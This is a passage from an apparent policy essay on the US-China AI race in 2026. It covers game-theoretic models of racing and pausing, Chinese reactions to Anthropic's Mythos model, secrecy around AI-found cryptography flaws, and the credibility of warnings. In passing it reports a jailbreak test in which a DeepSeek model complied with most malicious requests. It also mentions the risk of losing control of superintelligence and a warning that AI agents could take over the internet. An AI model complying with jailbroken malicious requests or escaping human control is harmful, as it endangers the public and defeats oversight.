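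*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by contrast, finds that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In its model, two firms continually adjust how fast they advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Disaster can happen only when the most capable model is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader can stop and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before the other responds.

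The two models give different results partly because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can react. Governments also compete continuously, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether governments should be open about their progress. But it describes firms that care about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might apply to the United States and China.

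In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, a joint pause is stable under their formulas once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would pause whatever its rival did only if losing control were about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

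Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also lowers both thresholds in this model, because neither side can be confident of winning. A striking demonstration may remove some of that doubt. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless think a pause is becoming more plausible, and cite opinion polls, scientists' statements and government action since 2023 as signs that people see losing control as more harmful than they used to. But part of this evidence was already out of date, because President Trump had cancelled the Biden order they mention. They offer no comparable evidence on whether governments now value the prize more. Two of the seven researchers are from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause.

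### How China read Mythos

Most Chinese commentators took Anthropic's claims about Mythos seriously. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of reactions from the spring of 2026, describes a mood of grudging respect. Many were troubled that China had no access to the model. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies ran much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. Anthropic's partners could repair their systems quickly, while Chinese firms had to look for the same flaws on their own. The analysts expected the gap in security technology to widen.

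Some in China concluded that the country had to catch up. Li Yan, a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, called the appearance of Mythos a "strategic juncture in breaking the West's technological monopolies" in *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026). He described Anthropic's group of partners as an exclusive club, and warned that China's security would be in grave danger if other countries cut China off from advanced models and chips. In June, a co-founder of Zhipu AI said publicly that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The same month, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported on Chinese developers' efforts to catch up after Anthropic said Mythos was getting closer to improving itself.

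Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave a more personal account in a blog post that spread widely in September. As translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu expected AI to match his own specialist work within a year. He kept working on it because he believed other companies would build it anyway, and wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He compared the prospect of Anthropic alone controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. His reasoning seems similar to that of the Manhattan Project's scientists, whose project began partly out of fear of a German bomb, except that he saw an American company as the threat.

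American leaders have also put the race first at times. In the spring, Trump delayed an order on voluntary reporting of new models because he did not want to threaten the American lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The shorter order he signed in June ruled out compulsory licences. In September, as calls for a slowdown grew, he said "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News.

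It is harder to show that Mythos made anyone race faster. China wanted its own chips and models long before April 2026, and Li's article also calls for international cooperation on AI risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards human-level AI. They found that most of its influential policy advisers doubted such AI was near, and that the government cared more about spreading existing AI through the economy. They thought American companies were racing each other and using China as a justification. Their article predates Mythos, so it cannot show whether Chinese priorities changed afterwards.

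Fear also led to some cooperation, including the US-China channel for AI incidents and support for a slowdown from the leaders of rival companies. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Mythos clearly gave Chinese advocates of self-reliance a new argument, but statements like Li's and Liu's do not show that China spent more or trained models sooner because of it.

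### Should one side get ahead first?

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, argues that the United States should build a large lead over China in AI. It asks the American government to close loopholes in its chip controls and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

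Part of the argument is that a close race makes everyone less careful. Armstrong's model gives this some support, since a leader who is comfortably ahead can take more precautions. Anthropic also cites evidence that Chinese companies were less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. An American government testing centre found that when testers used a common trick to get past safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested.

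But a policy of getting ahead can raise the stakes for the country that falls behind. Anthropic predicts that a commanding lead would deter aggression, let democracies set the rules for AI, and give the United States leverage over China on trade and other matters. In terms of the game, Anthropic is telling Chinese readers that *V* is very large. The paper quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote after Mythos that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic uses the remark to show how far ahead the United States is, but it could just as well explain why China would hurry.

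China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written before the May summit, makes the opposite prediction to Anthropic's. Citing the Soviet Union as a precedent, it argues that credible talks on controlling AI will not be possible until China has comparable models, and that China's incentive for sabotage grows as it sees itself falling further behind. The essay still reflects some of Anthropic's distrust, since it also argues that the United States should tie deeper cooperation to changes in how China uses cyberweapons.

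The nuclear record does not settle which side is right. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when the United States had a monopoly on the bomb. But Soviet leaders agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 partly because they thought the Americans were ahead in that technology. One country's lead may help persuade a rival to negotiate if the rival fears what comes next and still has something to bargain with.

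The policy also creates practical problems. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to the computing power behind frontier models. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Dario Amodei's essay arguing for both a slowdown and continued chip controls a "Cold War playbook". Hostile language may also reduce public support for cooperation at home. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times, mentions a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against a common threat, though the study did not cover political leaders.

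*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether a race would leave the leader enough time for safety. The faster companies advance, the less time researchers have to study systems at each level of capability, and competition draws people and computing power away from that work. A lead helps only if the leader uses it to take precautions, and a government afraid of losing the lead has a reason to skip them.

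*Before parity* proposes a way to show a new danger without simply widening the gap. When a model far exceeds the state of the art, its makers would observe a "defensive catch-up period". China would promise to do the same if one of its models pulled ahead. In return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to check selected Chinese firms' software for flaws, with a cap on each firm's usage. This would reduce the harm that the IDC analysts complained about. But American officials would have to accept that repairs make Chinese systems harder to spy on, and Chinese firms would have to show their source code to an American company.

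### Discoveries that help attackers

A convincing demonstration may give away what makes it dangerous. This problem became acute in early December 2026 over cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and let only a small team continue, in coordination with the agency.

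The companies announced no pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. Constantin reports that the companies will not publish their methods and plan to switch systems by mid-2027. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how, by the time of the statement, a week of conflicting warnings had rattled financial markets, and officials and companies were coordinating to calm people.

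There is a good case for keeping the methods secret. A software company can repair a faulty program with an update, but replacing a cryptographic method may mean changing systems all over the world. Spies can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. Attackers can learn from even a vague announcement that there is something to find, and that may be enough for a rival government to put its best mathematicians on the problem.

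Secrecy also prevents outsiders from examining the danger and judging it for themselves. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. Because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American ones, a foreign government may suspect it of wanting the discoveries for itself. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

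A company could prove that it can exploit some weaknesses without revealing how. For example, a sceptical government could encrypt a test message and send it to the company, which could return the plain text. The government would learn that the danger was real, but also that a foreign company might be able to read its secrets, which would give it a strong reason to seek the same ability. Advance warning and help replacing vulnerable systems would reduce that fear more than the proof alone.

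### When nothing bad follows

Governments may stop listening if people warn of dangers that do not appear. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. It released only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Critics accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and in August two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model. When OpenAI released its own full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

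OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment, and the precaution had little downside. Many people nonetheless remember GPT-2 as the model that was supposedly too dangerous to release, though it now looks very weak. Spammers and propagandists later used better models for some of the purposes OpenAI had feared. The warning was early and, for GPT-2 itself, probably exaggerated. Amodei helped create GPT-2 as a senior researcher at OpenAI, so sceptics can bring up the episode whenever he gives a new warning.

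Research on tornado warnings suggests that false alarms can do harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. Tornadoes are common enough for people to learn how often the warnings are right. Nobody can work out such a rate for AI catastrophes, so officials may judge warnings about AI by one or two memorable cases.

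A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. Amodei predicted in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. If companies slow down and nothing happens, he can say the slowdown worked, and a sceptic can say there was never any danger. According to Zhang, Chinese commenters were already dismissing Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmist, though their anger at his views on China makes it hard to tell how much the earlier warnings contributed to that reaction.

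Giving probabilities may help. In a 2015 study by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, participants deciding whether to treat a town's roads against ice followed advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing. A forecast that gives a disaster a 10 percent chance is also not mistaken if the disaster fails to happen. A warning should also have a date and name the abilities it depends on, so officials can check those parts even if the disaster never comes.

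### Companies that gain from alarm

AI companies can have commercial reasons to warn about AI's dangers. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). The company was talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if Amodei is sincere, a slowdown could help a leading company keep its lead.

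Chinese writers noticed this interest as soon as Mythos appeared. ChinaTalk translated an article from Founder Park, a Chinese technology outlet, which joked that selling access to models makes money, but "collecting protection money makes money too". In the article's imagined scheme, Anthropic would choose whom to protect based on how much they paid and whether they shared its values. Another Chinese commentator thought the restricted release reflected both real concern about safety and a wish to control prices. An analysis from Fudan University treats Anthropic's emphasis on safety as long-term positioning.

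Western sceptics questioned the size of the breakthrough. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport describes a test in which eight existing models all found one of the flaws Mythos had found, and quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying, "You don't need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found." The objection does not apply to the model's main advance, turning flaws into attacks.

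Alarm can also hurt the company that raises it, as Anthropic found when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that the company's warnings have led critics to accuse it of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. The risk of such restrictions is a reason to doubt the accusation of hype, since a company interested only in sales could advertise in safer ways.

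Officials do not have to work out a company's motives if someone else can check its claims, as Britain's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI did with Mythos. But independent testing can't settle Karpf's main concern, which is who should control the pace of development. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself and wants rules that change what companies gain by racing. Rules that made the leading company wait while others strengthened their defences would also be easier for rivals to believe in, because the company giving the warning would bear part of the burden.
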